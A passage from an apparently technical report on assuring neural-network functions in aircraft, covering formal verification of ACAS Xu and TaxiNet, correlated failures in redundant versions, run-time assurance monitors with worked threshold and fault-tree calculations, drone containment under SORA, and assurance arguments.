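| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated |

The 35 violations were acceptable because the property itself was wrong. The networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the other aircraft is far away. In the violation in the last row, the network's output did not match the table, as simulations had also shown, and the remedy was to retrain that network.

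Katz and colleagues also tested one network's local robustness at five inputs, with *δ* between 0.01 and 0.1. Three inputs were robust at every *δ* tested. The other two had counterexamples at 0.05 but none at 0.025. Larger regions took longer to check. For one input, the time rose from 6 seconds at the smallest *δ* to four hours at the largest. A stronger property, *global robustness*, requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs anywhere in the input space. To check it, the solver has to analyse two copies of the network at once, and Katz and colleagues managed this only for small networks.

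### One answer and a whole flight

One of the proved properties covers another aircraft 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, approaching head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. The networks never output "clear of conflict" in this situation. But the aircraft are approaching each other at over 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways in that time. If the two aircraft are at the same height, avoiding a collision depends on the networks' earlier advice and how the aircraft responded to it.

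Bak and Tran (2022) therefore analysed the *closed loop* in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. In a closed loop, each advisory changes the aircraft's heading, which changes the networks' next inputs. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to each advisory, and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They defined a near collision as coming within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

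They first rounded positions, speeds and angles to a grid, so that they could run the networks on a finite number of states instead of analysing their weights. Starting from the near collisions, they worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advice that led there. If no earlier states remain, nothing leads to that near collision. If the search reaches a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, it has found an encounter that the system handled from the beginning and failed to resolve.

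Bak and Tran divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, and the search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. When they replayed such encounters on the original networks without rounding, those failed too:

- A fast aircraft came into range and the system immediately ordered a turn, but its own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way.
- An aircraft was already moving away from the other's path, and the system turned it back into that path.
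- The advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before a near collision. At that moment, the angle to the other aircraft passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The direction had barely changed, but the network's input had jumped from one end of its range to the other, which Bak and Tran suspect was the cause.

In the first encounter, no single piece of advice has to be wrong. A check of separate outputs could pass every one of them.

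Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which the system was safe. They proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system had no near collisions when the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. But 1,000 feet per second is about 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, and the original networks failed at 964 feet per second.

The proof does not apply to the original networks, though developers could add the same rounding step to the system that flies, which would slightly reduce performance. The analysis also checks for near collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second, so a near collision could occur between two checks. Bak and Tran explain that analysts could cover these gaps by enlarging the sets of starting states.

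For comparison, they ran random simulations under the same ideal assumptions. A batch of 1.5 million encounters at equal height contained 17 near collisions on average. When the aircraft were losing vertical separation, the average was 0.07, so most batches would have contained none. The backward search finds such rare cases because it starts from the collision. It does not establish how often they would occur in service, which an engineer would need for a fault tree.

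Real sensors are noisy and real aircraft turn, so the speed range proved safe under ideal assumptions might not be safe in practice. The same assumptions make the counterexamples stronger, because sensor error can't explain a near collision that happens even with perfect sensors.

### When the input is an image

An analyst can calculate the ACAS Xu networks' inputs from the positions of the two aircraft using simple geometry. Camera images are harder to analyse because, as Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) point out in *NNLander-VeriF*, no mathematical model relates an aircraft's position to the image its camera records. Without such a model, an analyst cannot calculate what the network will receive after the aircraft moves.

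Researchers have mostly studied this problem on TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that follows the centre line of a taxiway or runway. Like the networks in the runway alignment system, TaxiNet uses a wing camera's image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance *p* from the line and its heading angle *θ*. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) checked this in 30-second simulated runs. These tests do not establish whether the aircraft would meet the requirement in conditions between those simulated.

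*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) tried to prove that an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second stays on the runway and moves towards its centre. It replaced the camera with a second neural network, which generates an image from *p*, *θ* and two extra numbers that stand for everything else that can vary in the scene. Joining this network to the steering network forms a single network with four inputs, which is small enough for a solver.

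The rest of the loop is a few lines of arithmetic. At each step of length Δ*t*, with speed *v* and a fixed length *L* in the steering model,

*p* becomes *p* + *v* Δ*t* sin *θ*, and *θ* becomes *θ* + (*v*/*L*) Δ*t* tan *φ*

where *φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ* is the steering angle, calculated from the network's estimates. The aircraft stops turning when the formula gives zero, so it settles where the network *estimates* that it is on the centre line. If the distance estimate is always 4 metres off and the angle is right, the aircraft will settle 4 metres from the line, well outside Boeing's limit. The images on which the network makes such errors therefore largely decide whether the aircraft meets the requirement.

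Any proof of this kind covers only images that the generator can produce. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the earlier analysis feasible. The researchers shrank the simulator's colour images from 200 by 360 pixels to 8 by 16 grey ones, trained a generator on them, and had the solver analyse a smaller network that imitated this generator. If no setting of the two extra numbers makes the generator produce rubber marks on the runway paint, the proof does not apply to runways that have them, and the solver's verdict would not reveal this.

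Other researchers have modelled the camera differently. Santa Cruz and Shoukry extend the landing controller's network so that existing solvers can answer questions about the whole landing as robustness questions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) models the camera and TaxiNet together and reduces the estimates to a small number of discrete positions. An analyst can estimate the probabilities in such a model by counting how often the network confuses one position with another on labelled images, so the result depends on how representative those images are. If the model also treats errors as independent, it won't capture long runs of similar errors, the same problem that undermined the sign detector's calculation.

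Proving local robustness requires no model of the scene, but the proof covers very little. *VeriX* (2022) applied a solver to taxiway images with pixel changes of up to 5%, meant to represent modest disturbances such as a change in brightness. A shadow across the taxiway can darken pixels by much more. For an image with 128 grey squares, allowing each square to vary by 5% of the full range in either direction covers about one part in 10¹²⁸ of all possible images. Most possible images are noise, but nobody can specify exactly which ones a camera might record.

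### How large a network the tools can handle

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Their developers compare them in an annual competition on hardware of equal cost. In 2025, participants had to fix their tools' settings before the organisers released the final test sets (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows some results for α,β-CROWN, which won in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

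| Network | Adjustable numbers | Property | Proved | Violated | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The ten Reluplex properties | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | Output stays close to a linear formula | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Predictor of wear in aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity and expected ranges | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
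| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu question with a limit of 116 seconds each, including the one on strong turns that Reluplex had failed to settle. The taxiing benchmark comes from the image-generator work described above. The benchmark covers single outputs, but an analyst can use the linear formulas, with a margin for error, to work out how the aircraft moves.

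A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winning verifier settled every question about it. The kind of calculation in each layer matters. The size of the input region matters too, since a small enough disturbance leaves most units in the same state.

Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One such network in the competition correctly classified 83.5% of small photographs in ten categories, and was provably robust and correct for 66.0% of them when each pixel could change by up to 2/255. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 correctly classified 57.2%, and was provably robust and correct for 35.5%.

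A file format introduced in 2026 lets a property refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once. Developers could use this to check whether a retrained network's output ever differs from the old network's by more than a set amount.

### Whether to believe the verdict

Solvers have bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong verdict or invalid counterexample. Rounding is another source of error, because most tools either assume exact arithmetic or, like Reluplex, use fast approximate arithmetic.

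A false proof is harder to detect than a false counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may be better at this kind of network, but it also gave ten wrong verdicts on other benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer benchmark, had left out most questions with known counterexamples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

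Two researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, which did most of the work. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, compared with the winner's 3,164, and gave no wrong verdicts. Writing a solver is different from writing a proof that another program can check. The competition does not yet require tools to supply such proofs, though Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal. Such proofs would be a large improvement for certification, because a regulator could rely on a small checker instead of a complicated solver.

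### What a proof is worth

Critics object that a proof is only as good as its property and its model of the surroundings. A talk published by the Topos Institute (2025) makes these dependencies explicit by dividing the proof for a whole system into three parts. For TaxiNet, they might be:

1. If the position estimates are accurate enough, the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the line.
2. If the network's raw output numbers are within certain limits, the estimates in metres are accurate enough.
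3. The network's raw outputs are within those limits for every image it can receive.

An engineer can prove the first part with an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a person's argument. According to the talk, this is infeasible for the third part because networks are huge and have no meaningful pieces to reason about separately, so that part needs a dedicated solver. The solver needs a mathematical description of every image the network can receive, which nobody has for a camera.

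Supporters reply that even a partial proof eliminates a class of errors. Once a solver shows that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" for a close aircraft straight ahead, developers do not have to estimate how often it does so. This is especially useful for a limit such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, which testing cannot demonstrate. The proof still depends on a correct solver and on a computer that runs the network as analysed. Agogino and colleagues therefore list formal methods as one kind of evidence, alongside requirements, data coverage and measured performance.

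I find the reply convincing for networks like those of ACAS Xu, whose few inputs have a clear physical meaning.

For them, the proved region can cover a known share of operation. If it covers 99.9% of encounters, the error ruled out by the proof can occur only in the other 0.1%, and engineers can concentrate their tests there. Nobody can calculate that share for a camera network, so the first part of the TaxiNet argument is more useful to prove. It needs no model of the camera, and it establishes how accurate the estimates have to be. Developers can then measure that accuracy on real images, or use a run-time monitor to check the aircraft's position in flight.

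## Redundancy and run-time assurance: limiting a function that cannot be fully verified

If engineers can show only that a learned function gives an unsafe output less than once in 10,000 hours, the rest of the aircraft has to provide the remaining reduction in risk. Engineers can add more versions of the function and let these outvote a wrong one, or add a simpler system that monitors the function and takes over when it fails. Both approaches rely on multiplying small probabilities together, so both depend on failures being independent.

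### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Copies of a frozen network make the same mistake on the same image, so they protect only against hardware faults. An obvious improvement is to have separate teams build separate versions, an approach software engineers proposed decades ago for hand-written code and called N-version programming. The teams work from one specification, their programs run at once, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three versions each fail independently once in 10,000 runs, two or more will fail on the same run only about three times in 100 million.

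In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. (Leveson later developed STPA.) Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases, with a heavily tested 28th program supplying the right answers.

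Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures were independent.

Some pairs were much worse than that. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same case. A voter comparing the complete outputs of these two programs and a third from Virginia would have lacked a correct majority on at least 325 cases, which is slightly worse than using the first program alone.

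Some parts of the problem were hard for everybody, so students who had not copied from each other made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

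The programs were short, most of the students had little work experience, and all of them solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson did not call the method useless; they concluded that a system that combines several versions may be less reliable than theory predicts. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* raises a more basic difficulty. At the reliability aircraft need, no experiment can establish that versions fail independently, because joint failures would be too rare to count.

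### Separately trained networks

Networks can also fail together because their developers often train them on similar data. The runway alignment system that Paul and colleagues assess has three cameras and three networks. The extra cameras help if one lens is dirty, but they do not help with worn runway paint if none of the training images show it.

Some of the recent measurements come from language models, which are easy to compare in large numbers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested them on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

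Comparing the vote with the best model is a little unfair, since the vote includes weaker models. Even so, 15 independent models that were each right only 70% of the time would reach 95% by majority vote. Shared wrong answers are also the hardest to notice because, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, the models don't disagree in a way that would reveal the failure.

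These figures do not carry over directly to camera networks, but a small correlation is enough to spoil the calculation. Suppose two detectors each miss a fraction *p* of obstacles, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*. The probability that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If two channels each fail with probability *p* = 0.001 and their failures are uncorrelated, the probability that both fail together is one in a million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about 11 in a million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) considered road vehicles that combine cameras, radar and laser sensors, and also concluded that redundancy makes testing easier only if the correlation is extremely low.

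Disagreement between versions is still useful when the aircraft can respond to it safely. Knight and Leveson give the example of the Airbus A310, where two programs control the slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects without needing to determine which program was right, and the crew can land safely using backup procedures.

### Monitor, switch and backup

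Run-time assurance builds on this idea with a trusted monitor and a trusted backup. The standards body ASTM describes the architecture in F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which it wrote mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The system has five parts:

- The *complex function* is the untrusted part, such as a neural network or a component borrowed from a car.
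- The *input manager* checks the data that the trusted parts use. It might reject a compass heading above 360 degrees, or compare one sensor with another.
- The *safety monitor* watches the function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both.
- The *switch* connects exactly one source of commands to the aircraft at any time.
- The *recovery function* is the backup, which keeps the aircraft safe but may perform less well.

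The designer sets two limits. The outer one marks the edge of safe behaviour, and if the aircraft crosses it, the arrangement has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where the monitor switches to the backup. The monitor may return control to the function if its behaviour becomes acceptable again.

US Air Force F-16s already carry a system of this kind to prevent crashes into the ground. The untrusted function in this case is the pilot. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists the system's tasks, including predicting escape paths, deciding whether the aircraft needs to evade, and evading. The system takes control when impact is imminent and returns it once the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. It works regardless of why the pilot was flying toward the terrain, and the same would be true if a neural network were flying.

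The architecture also makes learned functions easier to update. Retraining a network invalidates its measured error rates, but the monitor and backup stay the same, and ASTM intends developers to be able to replace the untrusted function with little recertification. But the trusted parts have to meet the full standard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who took part in revising the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that if the function would have needed development assurance level A, the monitor, switch and backup need level A. A designer who can build the trusted parts without learning might use this architecture to get around the draft learning standard's ceiling at level C.

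Run-time assurance protects the aircraft only where both the monitor and the backup work. If *M* is the set of conditions in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *R* is the set in which some backup can keep the aircraft safe, the system covers *M* ∩ *R*. A monitor that needs GPS may not work beside a large hangar, and a backup that relies on braking may not work on ice. The designer has to add monitors or backups that work in those conditions, or keep the aircraft out of them.

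### How early the monitor has to act

The trigger threshold follows from the time and distance that the backup needs. Suppose a taxiing aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and the backup brakes it to a stop in a straight line. It is moving at 10 metres per second with its nose pointing 5 degrees away from the line. Detecting the problem and applying the brakes takes 1 second, and the brakes slow the aircraft by 2.5 metres per second squared. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the distance it needs is

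*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 10 + 20 = 30 metres

Over those 30 metres the aircraft drifts sideways by 30 × sin 5°, or 2.6 metres. The monitor must therefore act before the aircraft is 5.4 metres from the line.

This assumes that the heading stays the same during the delay, but the untrusted function is still steering. If it can turn the aircraft another 5 degrees in that second, the drift grows to 4.8 metres and the threshold falls to 3.2 metres. The monitor's position estimate may also be wrong, and allowing for an error of up to 1 metre reduces the threshold to 2.2 metres.

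| Speed (metres per second) | Stopping distance | Threshold if the heading holds | Threshold if the function keeps turning | The same, with a position error of up to 1 metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 m | 7.1 m | 6.5 m | 5.5 m |
| 10 | 30 m | 5.4 m | 3.2 m | 2.2 m |
| 15 | 60 m | 2.8 m | None | None |

At 15 metres per second, no position threshold would trigger early enough in the worst case. An aircraft on the centre line but pointing 5 degrees away from it could still end up more than 8 metres off. The monitor would have to limit heading or speed as well as position. Limits on separate quantities can miss dangerous combinations, as the XQ-58A team found with its command limiters.

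A threshold can also be too tight. If the aircraft normally strays up to 2 metres from the line under the network's control, a threshold of 2.2 metres will cause needless stops, and an aircraft stopped on a runway is a hazard to others. ASTM advises designers to set an acceptable false alarm rate and to prevent rapid switching back and forth.

Some aircraft allow much less time. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a six-rotor drone takes to tilt by 30 degrees after a motor fault, and treats that angle as the limit of recovery. It gives a range of 80 to 150 milliseconds and adopts a target of 100 milliseconds for detecting the fault and responding. But its example values give 93 milliseconds, so a response that only just met the target would come too late. The drone would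 also be rotating at over 600 degrees per second by then and would go past 30 degrees before any backup could stop it, so the threshold has to leave time for recovery as well as detection.

### The monitor in a fault tree

Suppose a learned function gives unsafe outputs at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and each would be catastrophic if nothing intervened. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, an independent monitor must miss no more than one in 100,000 of them, and the backup must always work. More generally, if the fractions are small, the rate of catastrophe is about

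10⁻⁴ × (*m* + *s* + *b*)

where *m* is the fraction that the monitor misses for reasons of its own, *s* is the fraction with a cause that also blinds the monitor, and *b* is the probability that the backup fails when needed.

| Monitor misses (*m*) | Shared causes (*s*) | Backup failures (*b*) | Catastrophes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | None | None | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 in 100,000 | None | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ |
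| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | None | 10⁻⁶ |

In the last row, the rate is a thousand times the limit even though the monitor catches nearly all of the other 99% of unsafe outputs. Improving the monitor on those outputs would barely lower the rate. The shared cause might be low sun that misleads both the network and a monitor that uses the same camera.

The fault tree should also include false alarms. If the monitor needlessly switches to the backup once in 100 hours, and the backup fails once in 1,000 uses, needless switching alone causes 10⁻⁵ backup failures per hour. If those failures are catastrophic, the aircraft would be safer with fewer false alarms.

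Developers also have to show that *m* is small. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one unsafe output in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 independent unsafe outputs, and the monitor would have to catch every one. At 10⁻⁴ unsafe outputs per hour, the function would take 3 billion hours to produce that many, which is as long as it would take to test for the 10⁻⁹ limit directly. Developers could create unsafe outputs artificially, but these might differ from the real ones.

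A simple limit largely avoids this problem. A monitor that compares the aircraft's distance from the centre line with a fixed number will detect an excursion whatever caused it. Engineers can verify the comparison by conventional means. They must still estimate how often the measured position is wrong, but for a conventional position sensor they have failure rates and long experience to draw on.

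Giacomossi and colleagues do a similar calculation for their drones, which search for missing people. They assume that a flight computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and that the monitor's hardware fails undetected at 10⁻⁸ per hour. To keep crashes below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the monitor must catch more than 99.91% of the flight computer's faults. This figure does not apply to the untrusted software that plans the drones' movements. If the planner gave a dangerous command once in 100 hours and the monitor caught 99.91% of them, about 9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour would get through, 90 times the limit. The formula also leaves out failures that share a cause. The work is a design study, and the system has not been flown.

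### Taxi trials with badly trained networks

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration that Collins Aerospace carried out with Boeing in a programme run by DARPA, the US military research agency. A network estimated the position of the centre line from camera images and guided the aircraft's steering. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the line without using the network. One used GPS, another conventional image processing, and the third inertial sensors, which measure acceleration.

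A selector chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A second program predicted where the aircraft would come to rest and ordered it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids some needless stops. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

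The team then deliberately tested poorly trained networks. One network trained only on morning images guided the aircraft at four in the afternoon, and another trained only on afternoon images guided it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe.

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) reports tests in a simulator and on a small aircraft. The tests also used tools from the University of California, Berkeley, and the company SGT. On the aircraft, the system detected an obstacle during taxiing and steered around it. When the team added noise to the camera feed or obscured it, the system stopped the aircraft until it could continue safely.

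These tests show that the mechanism can catch serious defects, but not how often it would miss one. The monitors are also not fully independent of one another. The image-processing monitor uses a camera and can reset the position that the GPS monitor works from, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of the other two estimates is better. If rubber marks on the paint caused an image-processing error, that error could spread to the other two monitors.

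### Trials in flight

The same group then applied the idea to collision avoidance and tested it in flight. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) outlines the set-up. When another aircraft came too close, a neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a way around it. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft under each plan, checked whether they would stay far enough apart, and selected a plan. The scenarios included different angles of approach, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network.

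The monitor can prevent unintended behaviour from breaking the separation limit, as long as the other aircraft flies roughly as predicted. The abstract of a talk on the flights, *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, overstates this by describing run-time assurance as guaranteeing the absence of unintended behaviour. Cofer reports that formal verification of a Boeing collision-avoidance network did find unintended behaviour, in which the network failed to turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A monitor of this kind should reject such a plan, but developers would still want to correct the network, and ASTM says that run-time assurance should not make up for poor design.

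*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a more recent trial, flown in September 2024 on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. As the aircraft approached a limit, the software smoothly blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller, rather than switching abruptly between them. It passed all 14 test points, including some in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. If these were 14 independent trials, the failure probability could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. The untrusted commands in this trial came from a person, though in principle the same software could limit those of a neural network.

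Ancel (2024) describes NASA flight tests with small drones, in which the assurance software ran separately from the untrusted autopilot and could carry out emergency actions automatically or through a pilot. Human backups remain common in this research. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) describes a planned formation flight in which a network would control one aircraft and a monitor would prevent collisions. A safety pilot would watch throughout, ready to take over, and the pilots would end the test if unforeseen conditions arose. These precautions are sensible for an experiment, but a successful flight would not test whether the system is safe without a pilot.

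Fast manoeuvres leave people little time to intervene. In mock dogfights between an X-62A flown by machine-learned software and a crewed F-16, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. If that was their closing speed, they would have closed that distance in little more than a second.

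### Functions that a monitor can and cannot protect

In a 2020 talk, Cofer questioned the whole approach, asking whether engineers can define a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. Whether they can do so depends on the function.

| Learned function | What a monitor could check | Possible backup |
|---|---|---|
| Steering while taxiing | Distance from the centre line, by GPS | Stop |
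| Flying at low altitude | Height above mapped terrain | Climb |
| Avoiding aircraft that broadcast their position | Predicted separation | Conventional avoidance software |
| Steering just after touchdown | Distance from the centre line, by GPS or a radio beam | A second steering system, since the aircraft cannot stop in time |
| Finding a runway by camera without GPS or radio guidance | Little without a second sensor | Climb away, if there is enough fuel |
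| Spotting unmapped obstacles or signs by camera | Little without a second sensor | Stop, but only if something detects the miss |

Run-time assurance suits the first three functions well because a conventional sensor can measure the danger and a simple action removes it. The FAA's ACAS X software is a candidate backup for collision avoidance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (2026) describes flights that tested the software near airports.

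Steering after touchdown has a clear limit, but a suitable backup is hard to provide. The aircraft could leave the runway in about 4 seconds, while braking to a stop from 60 metres per second at 3 metres per second squared takes 20 seconds, so the backup has to steer. For that it needs its own reliable source of position, and an aircraft that has one may not need the network.

Designers may still have reason to use a network for its performance while relying on a trusted monitor and backup for safety. A monitor can be much less precise than the function it checks. A position estimate accurate to 3 metres may be too rough for smooth steering but still good enough to show that the aircraft is 10 metres off the line it should follow. A conventional backup may also be safe but slow, for example if it stops the aircraft on the taxiway whenever there is doubt.

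Perception is hard to monitor without a second sensor. If the "No Entry" sign detector misses a sign, its output is the same as for an empty taxiway. A monitor could catch the miss only if it had other information that the sign was there. An airport map could provide this for permanent signs, but not for a temporary sign or a vehicle in the way. Detectors of unfamiliar images are a weak substitute because they reject many good outputs and accept many wrong ones.

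*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* tries to find conditions on the behaviour of a neural network used for taxiing that would be enough to keep the aircraft safe. Developers could use these conditions to test the network or monitor it in operation. The conditions define the required behaviour precisely, but an output can look plausible and still be wrong about the scene.

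Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* recommends optical sensors because they keep working when radio interference disturbs satellite navigation. But if an aircraft relies on its camera network when GPS is jammed, it cannot use GPS, the usual monitor, to check the network. Suppose the network gives unsafe outputs at 10⁻⁴ per hour and jamming affects one flight hour in 1,000. Unmonitored unsafe outputs alone then occur at 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the limit for a catastrophic failure. The aircraft needs another source of position or a safe way to stop relying on the network when jamming starts.

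### Limiting where a drone can crash

With small drones, engineers can also make failures less harmful by flying where few people are. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to judge such flights. Europe uses it for drone operations in its medium-risk category.

In version 2.5, the operator first rates the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people per square kilometre below. Measures that reduce the harm, such as a parachute, can lower this rating. The operator separately rates the chance of meeting other aircraft. Together, the two ratings give a level from I to VI, which determines how much evidence the operator must provide about the drone, the crew and the procedures.

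Where a drone flies can affect the risk to people on the ground more than the quality of its software does. Suppose a drone goes out of control once in 1,000 flight hours and hits anyone within an area of 50 square metres. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, it would hit an average of 5 × 10⁻⁷ people per flight hour. Over a town with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same drone with the same software would hit an average of 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is 500 times as many.

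This benefit disappears if the drone can leave the farmland, so SORA also considers the neighbouring area and requires *containment*, meaning evidence that an out-of-control drone will not fly into it. If one loss of control in ten would end over the town without containment, the town would contribute 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 50 times as much as the farmland. Containment would have to stop 49 out of 50 of these escapes to make the two risks equal.

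Containment is often a form of run-time assurance. Nagarajan and colleagues describe ALAADy, a German study of uncrewed cargo aircraft that would fly over unpopulated land. A monitor checks the aircraft's position, without evaluating the autopilot's decisions, and ends the flight if the aircraft leaves a permitted area, known as a geofence.

The boundary needs a margin, just as the taxiing limit does. A drone flying at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres if the system takes 2 seconds to detect the problem and cut the motors. From a height of 100 metres, it then falls for about 4.5 seconds and could travel another 135 metres, ignoring air resistance. The boundary must therefore be at least 195 metres inside the edge of the safe area, with more allowance for wind and position errors. The monitor also needs a position source that is independent of the autopilot's. If both rely on the same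 GPS receiver, one wrong position could send the drone towards the town while the monitor still placed it over the fields.

Permission to fly under such limits gives little evidence about the learned function. The risk is low mainly because the land is empty and there is a means of ending the flight, so a network that often loses control might be acceptable there. A thousand hours without incident over farmland would not show that the network could choose a safe landing place in a town. Containment also does not protect the few people inside the permitted area.

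Giacomossi and colleagues place their search flights, which go beyond the operator's sight over sparsely populated land, at level IV. At this higher level of risk, they say, SORA requires compliance with recognised airworthiness standards. Developers then face the same problems with learned functions as they do on larger aircraft. Ending the flight is also no longer a safe backup once there are passengers on board.

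## Assurance arguments: joining partial evidence into a claim of safety

At the end of development, an applicant may have a hazard assessment, test results, a few proved properties and a run-time monitor, none of which shows on its own that the aircraft is safe. An assurance argument joins them into a structured set of claims, reasons and evidence with which the applicant tries to show that the system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers call the argument and its evidence an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim is about safety. *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) quotes a definition that requires the case to show that the system "will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment".

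### A short argument about the sign detector

The developers of the "No Entry" sign detector might argue as follows. The limit and the test size come from the earlier calculation, and the other figures are invented.

| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system fails to confirm at most 2 signs in 10,000 |
| Evidence | A test of 15,000 encounters in which it missed none |
| Reason | If the true rate were above the limit, a test this long would probably have included a miss |
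| Assumption | Signs in service look like the signs in the test |
| Defeater | The 15,000 encounters were repeated passes of only 60 signs |

A *defeater* is a reason why the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it. Here the test results are accurate but may be much weaker evidence than they seem. If every pass of a sign gives the same result, the developers have only 60 independent tests. These would show with 95% confidence only that the probability of missing a sign is below about 5%, which is 250 times the limit.

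The developers could answer the defeater by testing more signs, narrow the claim to the 60 signs they tested, or leave the doubt on record for the regulator to weigh.

A real argument has many more claims. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw such an argument. The main claim goes at the top, and engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence. Assumptions and context go beside the claims that depend on them.

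### Arguments and checklists

A standard such as DO-178C instead lists the objectives, and the applicant and the regulator agree on how to meet them. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, call this a checklist approach and consider it efficient for mature technology, where experts already agree on what developers should do.

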